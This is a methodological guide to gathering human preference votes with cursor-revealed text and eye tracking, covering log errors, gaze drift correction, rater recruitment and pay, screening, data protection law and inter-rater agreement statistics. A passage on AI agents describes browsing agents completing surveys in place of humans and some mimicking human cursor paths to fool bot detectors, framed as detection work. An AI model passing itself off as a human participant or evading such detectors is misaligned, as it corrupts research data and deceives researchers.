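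- **First-pass time** is 300 ms, the time on the word before leaving it for the first time. Ding and colleagues used this as their main measure.
- **Later time** is 250 ms, everything after the first pass. Klerke and Plank call this a "late" measure, and for most words it is empty because readers never return.
- **Total time** is 550 ms, the figure that PreferRead would give.
- **Go-past time** is 750 ms, all the time from reaching the word until moving beyond it, including the trip back to "condiments".

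For preference annotation, the most useful distinction is probably between first-pass time and later time. A long first pass suggests the word was difficult or surprising. If the rater returns to the word after reading the other response, the added time is more likely to be spent comparing the two responses.

### When the log is wrong

*An Exploration of Cursor tracking Data* measured the percentage of time the cursor does not move, which is an easy-to-compute warning sign for ordinary logs. With blurred text, a motionless cursor leaves only a word or two readable, so a rater who leaves it on response B for 40 seconds is thinking or doing something else. The 4,000 ms limit removes that stop from the word times, but the reading path still includes a 40-second visit to B. The page should record when the rater switches to another tab or window, and the analysis should mark long motionless periods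 separately from reading.

The cursor can also be on a different line from the one the rater is reading. Popescu and Nisioi used a clear area of 102 pixels and placed the lines 55 pixels apart. If the clear area is centred on the cursor, it reaches about 51 pixels up and down, not quite to the middle of the neighbouring lines. With lines 25 pixels apart, a rater could read the lines above and below without moving the mouse, and the log would assign that time to the line in between.

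On a touch screen, a finger hides the word it is meant to reveal, and there is no cursor position to record between touches. A study that reveals text under the cursor should therefore exclude phones and tablets from the start. It should also record whether each movement came from a mouse, pen or finger, because some laptops accept all three.

When a rater resizes the window or zooms in, the text wraps differently and the words move. If the log contains only screen coordinates, the cursor will then be matched to the wrong words. Text that loads or expands after the page opens causes the same error. Hienert and Krämer describe an earlier gaze tool that stored each web page once, after loading, and so couldn't account for menus or content that appeared later. Their plugin matches gaze to the page as it is at that moment. For a cursor log, the page should record the word under the cursor immediately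 and save all the word positions again whenever the layout changes.

In some browsers, the page may not register a word that scrolls under a still cursor until the mouse moves again, so the log adds the extra time to the previous word. The page can avoid this by checking what is under the cursor after every scroll. The log should also record when scrolling, rather than mouse movement, brought a word under the cursor.

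Words don't work well as a unit of measurement in tables and code. A line of code might contain a 40-character expression with no spaces, and crossing it at 30 ms per character takes 1.2 seconds, far more than the lower limit. In a table, raters may read down a column, so a series of short vertical moves can be careful reading. The simplest solution is to treat each table cell or line of code as one unit and exclude these units from comparisons with ordinary prose.

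Lost events are harder to notice. If the event marking the cursor's exit from a word is missing, the stop appears to last until the next event, so a 200 ms stop can turn into one of several seconds. Events can also be lost when the connection fails or the browser crashes. Hienert and Krämer's plugin keeps data in the browser and sends them to a database every five seconds, or when the rater changes or closes the tab. A crash between transfers could therefore erase up to five seconds of data, which could include a final look at one response. If the events are numbered, a jump from event 812 to 830 shows that 17 are missing.

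### Matching gaze to words and lines

An eye tracker adds uncertainty about where the rater was looking. *Advancing Dynamic-Time Warp Techniques for Correcting Eye Tracking Data* (2024), which covers reading source code, explains that a horizontal error shifts the gaze to another word and a vertical error shifts it to another line. In prose, a vertical error is often worse, because it can make it look as if the rater read a claim a dozen words away from where they were looking.

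To match fixations to words in OASST-ETC, Lopez-Cardona and colleagues took a screenshot of each response and used text-recognition software to draw a box around every word. They assigned each fixation to the nearest box and discarded fixations too far from any text. They also dropped the first fixations, which often fell on the central cross that raters were told to look at. Researchers who show text in a browser can get the boxes directly from the page and avoid recognition errors.

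The recorded gaze position also tends to slide up or down over time, which researchers call vertical drift. *EMTeC*, a collection of eye movements from people reading machine-generated texts, lists small head movements, changes in pupil size and watery eyes among the likely causes. Drift often varies across the screen. In one *EMTeC* example, the recorded gaze is too high near the middle and too low at the ends of lines near the bottom, so moving every point by the same amount can't correct it.

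Raters looked at the cross before each response, so Lopez-Cardona and colleagues measured how far the recorded gaze was from it and shifted the later fixations by that amount. They kept the shift only if it brought the fixations closer to the words on average, and excluded the response if the distance was too large with or without the shift. This check misses errors of exactly one line, because lines of text are evenly spaced and the fixations still land on words.

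The other correction deals with sudden changes of line. If the nearest word was on a different line from the previous fixation and further to the right, they treated the change as drift and moved the fixation back to the previous line, because readers of English normally jump left to start a new line.

The rule also erases some real movements. A rater at the start of line 3 who glances back at the end of line 2 moves to a different line and to the right, so the rule puts the glance on line 3. The same thing happens when someone skims diagonally down a response. OASST-ETC can still support averages for whole responses, but its processed data are a poor source for how often raters look back to an earlier line. The team also released the raw gaze positions, so other researchers can try different rules.

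There are many other methods, and *Algorithms for the automated correction of vertical drift in eye-tracking data* (Carr, Pescuma and colleagues, 2021) is the standard comparison of the automated ones. *On the Validity and Benefit of Manual and Automated Drift Correction* (2025) describes a method called *segment*. For a text of ten lines, it finds the nine largest jumps back to the left, treats them as line changes, and assigns the fixations between them to lines 1 to 10 in order.

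That works for someone who reads every line once, but it could be seriously misleading for raters, because many stop before the end. If a rater reads six of the ten lines, the method still needs nine line changes, so it will count smaller backward movements as the missing changes. This spreads the fixations over all ten lines and makes an abandoned response look finished. A study of raters should use a method that can leave lines without fixations.

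A person can also correct the lines by hand, which takes time but can account for re-reading and skipping. *Combining automation and expertise* reports that its tool was 44% faster than working entirely by hand. The software suggests corrections, and a person accepts or changes them. This assisted method is a reasonable compromise for a few hundred responses, especially if a second person corrects a sample without seeing the first person's decisions.

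### A log that others can reuse

Two programs can process the same recording differently without anyone noticing. When Hienert and Krämer checked their plugin against a commercial program, they had to adjust the line height because the same font at the same size looked slightly different in each. They also found by trial and error that the commercial program assigns a third of the space between two words to the earlier word and the rest to the later one. After these adjustments, the measures from the two programs correlated at 0.96 or higher, though the test used one person reading one paragraph.

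Other researchers can only repeat such a check if the original positions and rules are available. The following files are enough to recompute every measure above:

| File | One row for each | What to save |
|---|---|---|
| Text | Word shown | Item, section, word number and exact characters |
| Layout | Word, again after every change of layout | Time, and the position and size of the word's box |
| Events | Cursor movement, scroll, click or change of window | Event number, time, type, screen position, section and word |
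| Votes | Item rated | Times of display and vote, side of each response, choice and reason |
| Sessions | Rater | Random code, browser, pointing device, and size of the clear area |
| Settings | Version of the processed data | Time limits, shortest section visit, and the rules for words, spaces, loops and averages |

Event times should come from a timer that only counts up, because a computer can reset its ordinary clock while a rater is working on an item.

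A 210 ms stop on "mustard", the sixth word of a response, would look like this in the events file:

| Event | Time (ms) | Type | x | y | Section | Word |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 412 | 31,040 | Enter | 318 | 402 | A | 6 |
| 413 | 31,130 | Move | 341 | 403 | A | 6 |
| 414 | 31,250 | Leave | 379 | 402 | A | 6 |

Each event should stay in the file even if the analysis ignores it. The DiLi Lab's code writes the raw data, the merged stops and the reading measures to separate folders, so a researcher who prefers a limit of 100 ms can start again from the raw data. Publishing only the final bins would make that impossible.

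The project should also publish a small test with its code. The test could use the eight word stops and five section visits above and list the expected coverage, bins and path. A new user who gets bin 3 for word 8 will know that their software uses the sample standard deviation.

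## Recruiting raters, getting consent and screening their work

Even an accurately recorded cursor log can be useless if the rater misunderstood the task, rushed it or let a chatbot do it. Good recruitment and training prevent many of these problems, which are hard to detect in the finished data.

### Who takes part

De Langis and colleagues recruited raters on Prolific, a website where researchers hire people for paid studies. They accepted only native English speakers with an approval rating (the share of past work that researchers had accepted) of at least 95%. Chang and colleagues collected IFLLM, their dataset of gaze and mouse movements during chatbot conversations, on Amazon Mechanical Turk (MTurk), a marketplace for small online jobs. They began with "master" workers, a status MTurk gives to people with a strong record, and later admitted others with a 97% approval rating and at least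 10,000 approved tasks.

Requiring high ratings is weak protection against raters who use chatbots. Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, gave the same survey about drones to roughly 50 people on Prolific and 50 on MTurk, all with ratings above 98%. Signs of chatbot use, such as copying questions and pasting in answers, appeared for 8% of people on Prolific and 83.7% on MTurk. The MTurk figure includes people who said they had used AI, though they may have clicked that answer at random.

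Approval ratings don't reveal chatbot use, because researchers rarely reject submissions. *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) linked people's ChatGPT histories to their Prolific records and found that researchers approved 99.6% of submissions made with ChatGPT's help and 99.7% of the others.

The choice of platform probably matters more than the rating. *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers* compared 5,200 respondents from ten platforms. Platforms with their own panel of participants gave better data than marketplaces that combine several suppliers, and cost less per usable response despite higher prices. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* reports that Prolific, which has its own panel, funded the study. However, Xu and Malkin also found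 a large gap between Prolific and MTurk, in Prolific's favor.

A project should also limit how much work each person does. Reading habits differ between people, so a dataset that comes largely from a few raters mostly describes those raters. PreferRead gave every rater ten items, whereas 27 people completed 80% of the tasks in IFLLM. Butenko's *Modeling human preference* describes a project that capped raters at 30 comparisons a day. At 10 to 15 minutes each, that still allows five to seven and a half hours of work a day, so a cap meant to prevent tiredness would have to be much lower.

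### Instructions and practice

PreferRead's tutorial included two examples and two practice items. Its instructions were to read normally and to read both responses "carefully". These instructions conflict when a response is obviously bad, because many people would normally stop reading it after a line or two. PreferRead's raters often skipped the endings despite the instruction to read carefully, so they might have skipped more without it.

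For a study of reading, a more neutral instruction would be: "Read as much or as little of each response as you need to make your choice." It doesn't require raters to finish or encourage them to stop early. De Langis and colleagues propose adding comprehension questions about the later parts of responses to encourage raters to finish. That would suit a project mainly meant to collect thorough votes, but it would change the behaviour that a reading study is meant to observe.

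The instructions should not mention speed. *Improving Data Quality via Pre-Task Participant Screening in Crowdsourced GUI Experiments* (2026) cites a study in which people had to point at targets "as fast and accurately as possible". Online participants moved faster and made more errors than those in a lab.

Practice should include feedback. In Butenko's project, raters completed five training tasks and received detailed comments on each. Some of the rating criteria had checkable answers, such as whether a response was factually correct. When raters are asked only which response they prefer, feedback on their choices would teach them to copy the builder's taste. Feedback on how they use the interface is safer, such as telling them that they left the cursor between two lines.

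PreferRead did not let raters go back, so someone who clicked ahead by accident lost the item. De Langis and colleagues suspect that this explains some of their nearly empty records. A confirmation button would prevent most of these losses.

Raters should also have similar amounts to read, so PreferRead balanced the length of each person's items. Otherwise, at 315 milliseconds per word, one rater could spend under three minutes reading ten of its shortest items while another spent about 43 minutes reading ten of its longest for the same pay.

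### Pay that allows for slower reading

de Langis and colleagues do not report how long raters took to earn PreferRead's $3, but their other figures allow an estimate. Raters who agreed with each other spent about 315 milliseconds per word on the responses. If they read the prompts at the same speed, an average item of 356 words took 112 seconds and ten items took almost 19 minutes.

| Assumption | Estimated time | Hourly pay at $3 | Payment needed for $12 an hour |
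|---|---|---|---|
| Ten items at 315 ms per word | 19 minutes | $9.63 | $3.74 |
| The same, plus a five-minute tutorial | 24 minutes | $7.60 | $4.74 |
| Ten items at 450 ms per word, plus the tutorial | 32 minutes | $5.68 | $6.34 |

These estimates rely on a guess at the tutorial's length and leave out the time to vote and choose a reason. It is also unclear whether the paper's time per word includes long pauses. Still, the pay was probably below $12 an hour, the rate that Schroeder and colleagues say Prolific recommends. Paying all 300 raters $4.74 instead of $3 would have raised the cost from $900 to about $1,420, before platform fees.

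Schroeder and colleagues also increased the payment when a task took longer than they estimated. A project with blurred text should do the same, because reading speeds vary widely and a payment based on the average would underpay slower raters.

Raters in PreferRead's pilot were divided about the blurred text. Of 68 people who answered a survey afterwards, 20 mentioned the mouse tracking. Eight comments were positive, seven negative and five neutral. Some people found it fun or said the small clear area helped them focus, while the complaints were mainly about slower reading. de Langis and colleagues conclude that raters tolerated the method well and recommend adjusting pay for the extra time. A survey at the end can't include anyone who gave up, so a pilot should also count how many people quit partway through.

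### Screening raters by their behaviour

The idea of judging online work from the worker's behaviour goes back to Rzeszotarski and Kittur's 2011 paper. *Instrumenting the Crowd* recorded actions such as mouse movements, scrolling and key presses while people completed small online jobs, then trained models on these records to predict the quality of the work. This method is attractive for preference annotation because a vote often has no correct answer to check it against.

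Later results are mixed. Xu and Malkin found that people they suspected of using a chatbot switched browser tabs more often than others. But a rule that flagged people with many tab switches missed many suspects and flagged many other people. Both groups made nearly the same number of mouse clicks, averaging 72 and 69. In PreferRead, average word coverage was 58% among raters who agreed with each other and 57% among those who did not. Low coverage therefore didn't predict disagreement, although agreement is only a rough guide to vote quality.

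PreferRead's minimum coverage of 10% was a mild rule, which removed only 1.9% of trials, or about 57 of 3,000.

To screen workers, Chang and colleagues first required at least 70% accuracy in the webcam calibration. They then set minimums for how much of the gaze data fell on the responses and how much of the text the worker had viewed. Of 83 workers, 39 fell below at least one minimum. The team also read the summary each worker wrote after a conversation and removed 24 workers whose summaries were weak or vague. Using the minimums alone would have excluded at least 15 more people.

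The calibration threshold excludes people with poor cameras, even if they read carefully. The summaries show whether a rater understood the conversation, but only if the rater wrote them, which is doubtful on a platform where so many people seem to use chatbots.

### How a strict rule removes good votes

Suppose someone asks for a vegetarian dinner, and one of the two responses begins by recommending roast chicken. The prompt and responses have PreferRead's average lengths: 84 words for the prompt, 142 for the good response and 130 for the bad one. A rater's cursor registers on 50 words of the prompt and 78 of the good response, but only ten of the bad response, because the rater has already read enough to reject it. Coverage is 138 out of 356 words, or 39%.

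A 40% minimum would discard this sensible vote but keep the vote of someone who moved the cursor steadily over every line while listening to a podcast and then picked a side at random.

Strict rules about how much raters must read also distort the dataset. Raters can most safely stop early when one response is clearly worse, so discarding their votes removes easy decisions and leaves a larger share of close ones. Discarding them also makes raters seem to read more thoroughly than they do, because the votes of those who stopped early are missing.

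Test items with an obvious answer provide separate evidence. Schroeder and colleagues used four examples on which earlier raters had agreed strongly. In a preference task, a test item could pair a sensible response with nonsense. Someone choosing at random has a 1 in 16 chance of getting all four right. But a careful rater who makes a mistake on 5% of such items has a 19% chance of getting at least one wrong. If raters may make one mistake, almost 99% of these careful raters pass, but so do 31% of those who choose at random.

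Reading records can help separate these groups. A rater who misses one test item after reading both responses probably made a slip. The case for exclusion is much stronger if the rater uncovered almost no text on most items. Researchers should write down their exclusion rules before looking at the votes, judge each rater across all items, and have a person review the doubtful cases. They should keep excluded trials in the data, labeled as such, so that others can check whether the rules changed the results.

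### Raters who ask a chatbot

Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026) surveyed 155 researchers for *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* Of the 100 who had collected free text from online workers, 44 had noticed answers written by a chatbot. These figures don't show how many answers were affected, because a researcher who found one case counts the same as one who found hundreds.

Sehgal and colleagues provide the best estimate of how often workers use chatbots to complete studies. They examined 712,930 submissions to Prolific studies by 408 people who used ChatGPT at least weekly. These workers used ChatGPT for 1% of the submissions, and the rate did not clearly rise between December 2022 and February 2026. Five percent of the workers accounted for 64% of the submissions made with ChatGPT. The true rate of chatbot use could be higher because the team had no records from other chatbots,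 which most of these people also used. The rate across all Prolific workers could be lower because the study left out people who rarely use ChatGPT.

The rate of AI use depends heavily on the task and platform. *Artificial-Intelligence-Mediated Contamination in Online Research* puts reported use at nearly a third in online jobs that involve a lot of writing. AI use can also affect preference votes. In the study by Sehgal and colleagues, about half of the submissions involving AI included help with a choice, a rating or a short exact answer.

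Cursor-revealed text makes this kind of help less convenient. A screenshot would show mostly blur, so the rater would have to copy the text instead. The page can record that copying and any switch to another tab. If the rater does either and then votes with almost no text uncovered, they probably didn't decide alone. But a rater who reads both responses normally and then asks a chatbot which is better leaves an ordinary reading record with a pause in it.

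Written reasons are easier to check for chatbot help than votes are. Xu and Malkin flagged people who had copied at least ten words from the survey and pasted in at least ten words from elsewhere, as well as people who pasted an answer to every open question. These rules won't detect chatbot help with the vote itself, because a rater who only clicks a button has nothing to paste.

Completion time is a poor clue to chatbot use. In the survey by Velutharambath and colleagues, nearly two thirds of the researchers who had noticed chatbot use cited unusually fast work as a sign. Yet the people Xu and Malkin suspected of using chatbots took a median of 607 seconds, compared with 372 for everyone else. The difference could have arisen by chance, but it doesn't support the idea that chatbot users finish sooner.

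Blocking copy and paste can make responses worse. When Xu and Malkin blocked it on MTurk, 29% of responses were irrelevant or nearly empty. Asking people not to use AI is easy, and in the Prolific group that was asked, suspected use fell from 8% to zero. With 50 people in each group, the difference is only four people, too few to show that the request worked.

### AI agents that complete the task

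Some AI systems can operate a browser and finish a survey without the rater. Estimates of how often this happens vary. *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers* flagged 11–16% of respondents on MTurk and 1% or fewer on every other platform, but the flagged responses looked more like those of older, simpler bots than of AI agents. *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms* reports that 6–41% of participants failed its AI tests, depending on the platform. The two studies used different tests and platforms, so the difference in their results does not show that agents became more common.

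When agents are rare, even a good test can flag more humans than agents. In the second study, 2.4% of verified humans failed. Suppose a test with that error rate catches every agent, and 1% of 1,000 participants are agents. It would flag the ten agents and about 24 humans. If 16% were agents, it would flag 160 agents and about 20 humans.

A cursor log should expose many current agents. *FP-Agent* (Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria, 2026) compared seven browsing agents with 56 students on a test website. The students moved the mouse continuously, while the agents' cursors jumped straight to whatever the agents clicked. On a page with blurred text, such an agent would uncover almost nothing, and PreferRead's 10% rule would remove its votes. Its choice might still be sensible, because some agents read the text from the page's code, where it isn't blurred.

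Not all agents behave this way. *Whose Agent Are You?* (2026) recorded several agents moving the mouse between clicks and describes Skyvern's movement as human-like. Wang and colleagues also tested Skyvern and saw only jumps. The reason for the difference is unclear, but a rule based on one test may not hold for another version or website.

Agents can also imitate human movement deliberately. In *What Does It Take to Detect an AI Agent?*, Choudhary, Skhab and colleagues (2026) found that three detectors trained to tell humans from bots classified 30–39% of agent sessions as human. New detectors with a separate category for agents caught every agent session. They caught even those that replayed cursor paths recorded from real people, because the sessions contained other traces of automation.

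That result is less reassuring than it sounds, because some of the differences may come from the tasks. The people recorded were solving CAPTCHAs, the puzzles that websites use to block bots, while the agents filled in forms and read web pages. All the agent sessions also used the same model and automation tool. A convincing cursor path alone does not prove that a person was there, so it makes sense for a rating project to record clicks, scrolling and key presses as well as cursor positions.

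Some AI agents will refuse to take a survey or will disclose that they are AI. In February 2026, Xu and Malkin told three agents to complete their survey. Google's Gemini refused all 90 times. When the survey asked for human answers, Anthropic's Claude refused all 30 times, but Perplexity's agent completed 7 of 30. When Claude and Perplexity did finish a survey, they almost always admitted using AI if the survey asked. Newer agents may behave differently, but asking for human answers and asking about AI use add only a few seconds of reading.

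Raters should not automatically lose their pay because their records look suspicious. *Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research* (2025) warns that uncertain detection weakens confidence in exclusions and raises ethical concerns. Xu and Malkin paid everyone, including the people they suspected. A project can leave a doubtful vote out of its data without rejecting the submission. A rejection would damage the rater's approval rating.

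### What cursor and gaze records reveal

People move a mouse in characteristic ways, and some security systems use these patterns to recognise users. De Langis and colleagues acknowledge that their mouse-tracking data could reveal who took part, even though they removed direct identifiers. Details about a rater's computer add to the risk, because even a few can come close to identifying one person. In *FP-Agent*, the 56 students' browsers produced 57 distinct combinations of settings such as screen size and fonts.

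Gaze records can reveal personal information beyond a rater's preferences. Dyslexia affects eye movements during reading, so a file meant to record preferences could contain signs of a health condition. The picture experiments with MouseView.js measured how strongly individual students avoided disgusting images, which most raters would not expect to disclose either. IFLLM's records include whether the person's head was in the right position and when they looked away from the screen. Chang and colleagues did not save video, the most obviously identifying material, but the information in the gaze positions remains.

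### European data protection and AI law

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers any information about an identifiable person. Article 3 extends it to organisations outside the EU that monitor the behaviour of people in the EU, so an American laboratory with raters in France may have to comply. The law still applies if the project replaces names with codes but can link the codes to people.

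The GDPR sets stricter conditions for biometric data used to identify someone. These conditions would not normally apply to an analysis of reading, because it doesn't use the cursor path to work out who the rater is. They could apply to a project that compared mouse movements to find people with two accounts.

Under the GDPR, consent must be freely given and as easy to withdraw as to give. Employees may not feel able to refuse their employer, so a company that records its own staff will probably need another legal basis. Article 22 also restricts fully automated decisions with legal or similarly serious effects. Rejecting a rater's work and withholding their pay could qualify, which is another reason to have a person review each case.

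Since February 2025, the EU AI Act has banned using AI to infer people's emotions from biometric data at work, except for medical or safety reasons. The Act's examples of emotions include amusement and satisfaction, so a company could break the law by training a model to detect from raters' gaze whether a response amused them. The ban less clearly covers predicting which response raters prefer, because a preference is not necessarily an emotion.

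The Act also classifies AI systems that monitor and evaluate workers as high-risk, and its recitals (the explanatory notes before the articles) mention people who work through online platforms. A trained model that scores raters from their mouse movements would probably count as AI, but a fixed rule such as "exclude trials below 10% coverage" is unlikely to, because a person wrote it and the software only applies it. The Act exempts systems built and used solely for scientific research, but a company that screens paid raters for its products should not rely on that exemption. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying the high-risk duties, so projects need to check when they currently apply.

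### Consent and release

Raters should know about the recording before it starts. Xu and Malkin told participants that they would record their internet addresses, typing, clicks and mouse movements. For a study with cursor-revealed text, the consent page could read:

> While you work, we record where your cursor moves, what text it uncovers, and when you scroll, click or leave the page. We use these recordings to study how people compare texts and to find unusable answers. They do not affect your pay. You can stop at any time, and you can ask us to delete your data until the date below. After that date, we will publish the data without your name or account number.

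The full page should also say who runs the study, how long they will keep the data, and whether companies may train AI models on it. A webcam study needs a separate explanation of what the camera captures and whether any images leave the rater's computer. The project doesn't have to reveal its exact screening limits, because doing so would encourage raters to move the cursor just to meet them.

Most identifying details are unnecessary once the project has paid its raters and finished screening:

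| Data | What to do before release |
|---|---|
| Account numbers | Replace them with random codes, and delete the list linking the two when the withdrawal period ends |
| Internet addresses | Delete them |
| Webcam images | Process them on the rater's computer and never save them |
| Dates and times | Keep only the time since each item appeared |
| Browser and screen details | Reduce them to broad groups, such as "laptop with trackpad" |
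| Age and other personal details | Use age bands and combine small groups |
| Copied text and key presses | Delete them after screening |
| Written reasons | Have a person remove names and other identifying details |
| Exact cursor or gaze positions | Share them only with researchers who agree not to identify anyone |

Wang and colleagues converted IP addresses into scrambled codes before storing them. This offers limited protection if the method is known and uses no secret key, because a computer can scramble all of the about 4.3 billion addresses in the older, still common format and look for matches.

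Demographic details also need care when a group is small. About 3% of PreferRead's 300 raters, or roughly nine people, were Asian, so adding each rater's exact age and gender could identify one of them.

The hardest decision about publishing data is whether to include exact cursor positions, because they are personal but other researchers need them to check how a project matched movements to words. A reasonable compromise is to publish only when the cursor entered and left each word, which is enough to recompute coverage and reading paths. These times are still somewhat personal, but they leave out the detailed shape of each movement.

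## Measuring agreement between raters

The simplest measure of agreement is pairwise agreement, the share of rater pairs that chose the same response. Suppose three raters judge each of ten items, choosing between responses A and B. Each response keeps its label regardless of which side of the screen it appeared on.

| Votes | Items | Agreeing pairs |
|---|---|---|
| AAA | 3 | 9 of 9 |
| BBB | 2 | 6 of 6 |
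| AAB | 1 | 1 of 3 |
| ABB | 4 | 4 of 12 |
| Total | 10 | 20 of 30 |

Pairwise agreement is 66.7%, but two raters flipping coins would agree half the time. Chance-corrected statistics subtract the agreement that guessing would produce.

**Cohen's kappa** compares two particular raters. It equals (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement), where chance agreement depends on how often each rater picks each option. If one rater picks A on 80% of items and the other on 60%, their chance agreement is 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 56%. Observed agreement of 70% would then give a kappa of 0.32.

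**Fleiss' kappa** uses the same formula but calculates chance agreement from all raters' votes combined. The ten items received 15 votes for A and 15 for B, so chance agreement is 50% and kappa is 0.33.

**Krippendorff's alpha** is 1 − (observed disagreement / expected disagreement). Observed disagreement is 10 of 30 pairs, or 0.333. Expected disagreement is the chance that two of the 30 votes, drawn at random, are for different responses. Whichever vote is drawn first, 15 of the remaining 29 are for the other response, so the chance is 15/29, about 0.517. Alpha is therefore 1 − 0.333/0.517, or 0.36. With thousands of votes, alpha and Fleiss' kappa are almost identical.

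### Changing raters, ties and scales

Alpha suits a project like PreferRead, where the three raters changed from item to item. It works with any number of raters, missing votes and graded scales, as *Rating Roulette* (2025) explains. Fleiss' kappa also allows the raters to change, but its standard form needs the same number of votes on every item. *HelpSteer2* (2024) used Cohen's kappa because its 1,000 raters rarely shared items, but that seems a better reason to use alpha, since Cohen's kappa assumes fixed pairs of raters, as *Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?* (2025) points out.

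On a five-point scale, a project can measure disagreement between two raters by numbering the options from −2 to 2, with the tie at 0, and squaring the difference between their votes. The disagreement is then 1 between a tie and a "slightly better" vote, 4 between opposite "slightly better" votes, and 16 between opposite "much better" votes. Without this weighting, a tie would count as disagreeing with a "slightly better" vote as much as a "much better" vote for the other response does.

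Leaving ties out makes agreement look higher. In *Verifiable Visual Rewards Transfer from Synthetic Scenes to Natural Prompts* (2026), three people compared 400 pairs of images. When two raters both picked a winner, they agreed 83.8% of the time, but Fleiss' kappa with ties as a third label was only 0.49.

Researchers can also easily understate agreement by comparing the wrong labels. In *Same Words, Different Judgments*, Broukhim, Weibel and Jolly (2026) had people rate the same responses as text or audio, in varying order. Alpha for the text ratings was 0.23, but it fell to 0.03 when calculated from labels that recorded only whether someone preferred the first or second response shown, because people who liked the same response could have opposite labels. Any project that randomises sides must convert "left" and "right" back to particular responses before calculating agreement.

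Chance correction can mislead when one answer is very common. In *PairPref* (2026), one person approved all 200 items in a check and another approved 199. They agreed on 99.5% of the items, but chance alone would be expected to produce the same rate, so kappa was 0. Preference votes rarely have this problem, because each response usually wins about half the time. It could still arise with a rarely used "both bad" button, so raw agreement should always appear next to the corrected figure.

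### What PreferRead's alpha of 0.25 means

de Langis and colleagues report an alpha of 0.25. With two equally common options, expected disagreement is about 0.5, so raters disagreed on about 37.5% of pairs and agreed on 62.5%. Sampling error with 1,000 items is only about 0.04 either way, so the number itself is fairly precise. Its meaning is much less clear.

Two raters can agree on 62.5% of items for different reasons. Suppose every item has a better response, and each rater independently picks it 75% of the time. Both are right on 56.25% of items and both are wrong on 6.25%, which adds up to 62.5%. Or suppose a quarter of the items are clear to everyone and raters choose at random on the rest. They then agree on all the clear items and half the others, which also comes to 62.5%.

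More raters help if their mistakes are independent. If each rater picks the better response 75% of the time, the majority picks it 84% of the time with three raters, 90% with five and 95% with nine. If neither response is better on most items, extra votes can't make the winners of those items more meaningful.

Three votes per item cannot distinguish these explanations. Both predict unanimous votes on 44% of items, but if most items are coin flips, 43% of those unanimous results are accidents. Five votes per item would show a difference:

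| Split of five votes | Independent mistakes | Clear items and coin flips |
|---|---|---|
| 5–0 | 24% | 30% |
| 4–1 | 41% | 23% |
| 3–2 | 35% | 47% |

Two extra votes on each of 200 PreferRead items would be enough to distinguish independent mistakes from coin flips. Independent mistakes would produce about 82 items with a 4–1 split, while coin flips would produce about 47. The real data probably contain some of both.

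Broukhim and colleagues calculated the intraclass correlation, the share of variation in ratings that comes from differences between responses. It was 0.24 for one text rater and 0.74 for the average of about nine. The average was more reliable than a single rating, but a reliable average can still be a tie between two responses.

### Matching the original votes

PreferRead's raters chose the same response as the HH-RLHF label 59% of the time. Each label is one person's vote, so a fair benchmark is the agreement between two PreferRead raters, which was only slightly higher at 62.5%. The HH-RLHF raters had written the prompts themselves and knew what they wanted, which may explain the gap.

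de Langis and colleagues compare their 59% with the 63% in Bai and colleagues and conclude that agreement is reasonable. But the 63% is the agreement between Anthropic researchers and crowdworkers on about 320 comparisons, and Bai and colleagues call it "poor". They also suspect that the sample was unrepresentative, because their reward model did several points worse on it than on the full test set. With 320 comparisons, the margin of error is about five points, so PreferRead's figure is not clearly lower. It is similar to a result that disappointed the people who collected the data.

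### Agreement in newer datasets

Other recent projects report higher agreement, partly because they used different tasks and calculated agreement differently. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), experts with at least a master's degree compared long research reports. *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences* (2026) and *PADMÉ* (2026) collected human choices to study automatic judges. Zhang and colleagues calculated agreement for MultiPref, which has four votes on each pair of chatbot responses, and Wang and colleagues calculated it for HelpSteer3-Preference.

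| Source | Votes used | Pairwise agreement | Corrected for chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| de Langis and colleagues | Three per item | About 62.5%, from alpha | Alpha 0.25 |
| *PADMÉ* | Three per item | About 68%, from the share of unanimous items | Alpha 0.35 |
| *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* | Three experts per item, from a pool of 16 | 71.4% | Fleiss' kappa 0.43 |
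| *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences* | Every pair of raters on the same item | 72.1% | Fleiss' kappa 0.42 |
| Zhang and colleagues, on MultiPref | Four per item, on a graded scale | Not given | Weighted Cohen's kappa 0.27 |
| Wang and colleagues, on HelpSteer3 | The three most similar of up to five | Not given | Weighted Cohen's kappa 0.89 |

The last figure is high partly because Wang and colleagues calculated it after keeping only the three votes on each item that agreed most and dropping items on which even those votes were far apart. With only two options, this method would turn five coin flips into perfect agreement, because at least three of the five must match. The effect is smaller on HelpSteer3's six-point scale, but 0.89 measures agreement in the cleaned dataset, not among all the votes collected. The same kind of selection helped raise kappa for helpfulness scores in *HelpSteer2*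 from 0.465 to 0.706.

*TASTE* (2026), a dataset of preferences between AI-generated designs, reports that a single rater matched the majority of the other four 74.1% of the time. However, its formula divides the larger number of votes by five, so each rater's own vote counts toward the majority. If all five raters chose at random, the formula would give 69% on average.

Averages also hide differences between topics and people. Kappa for the research reports was 0.50 on law and regulation but 0.35 on the arts. In *PADMÉ*, kappa ranged from 0.12 to 0.63 across pairs of raters.

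A model can agree with human raters more often than the raters agree with each other. If raters independently pick the better response 75% of the time, two raters agree on 62.5% of items, while a model that always picks the better response matches 75% of individual votes and 84% of three-person majorities. In a study by Bai and colleagues, the largest reward model agreed with the researchers slightly more often than the crowdworkers did. Several papers still treat human agreement as the highest accuracy a model could reach. The paper on research reports calls its 71.4% agreement a practical upper bound, but that is too low.

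### Agreement on a mistake

High agreement does not show that the votes are good. If every rater picked the longer response, alpha would be 1. Broukhim and colleagues found that longer responses received higher ratings, and that the effect was stronger for text than for audio. The crowdworkers who often preferred responses with broken web addresses would also have agreed with one another.

Two groups of raters can each be unanimous and still disagree with each other. *Whose Gold?* (Jha, 2026) examined MultiPref, where two experts and two crowdworkers rated every item. The experts and crowdworkers picked opposite winners on 9.2% of the 2,885 items where both pairs were unanimous. These were the easier items, since the two experts disagreed with each other on about half of the full dataset.

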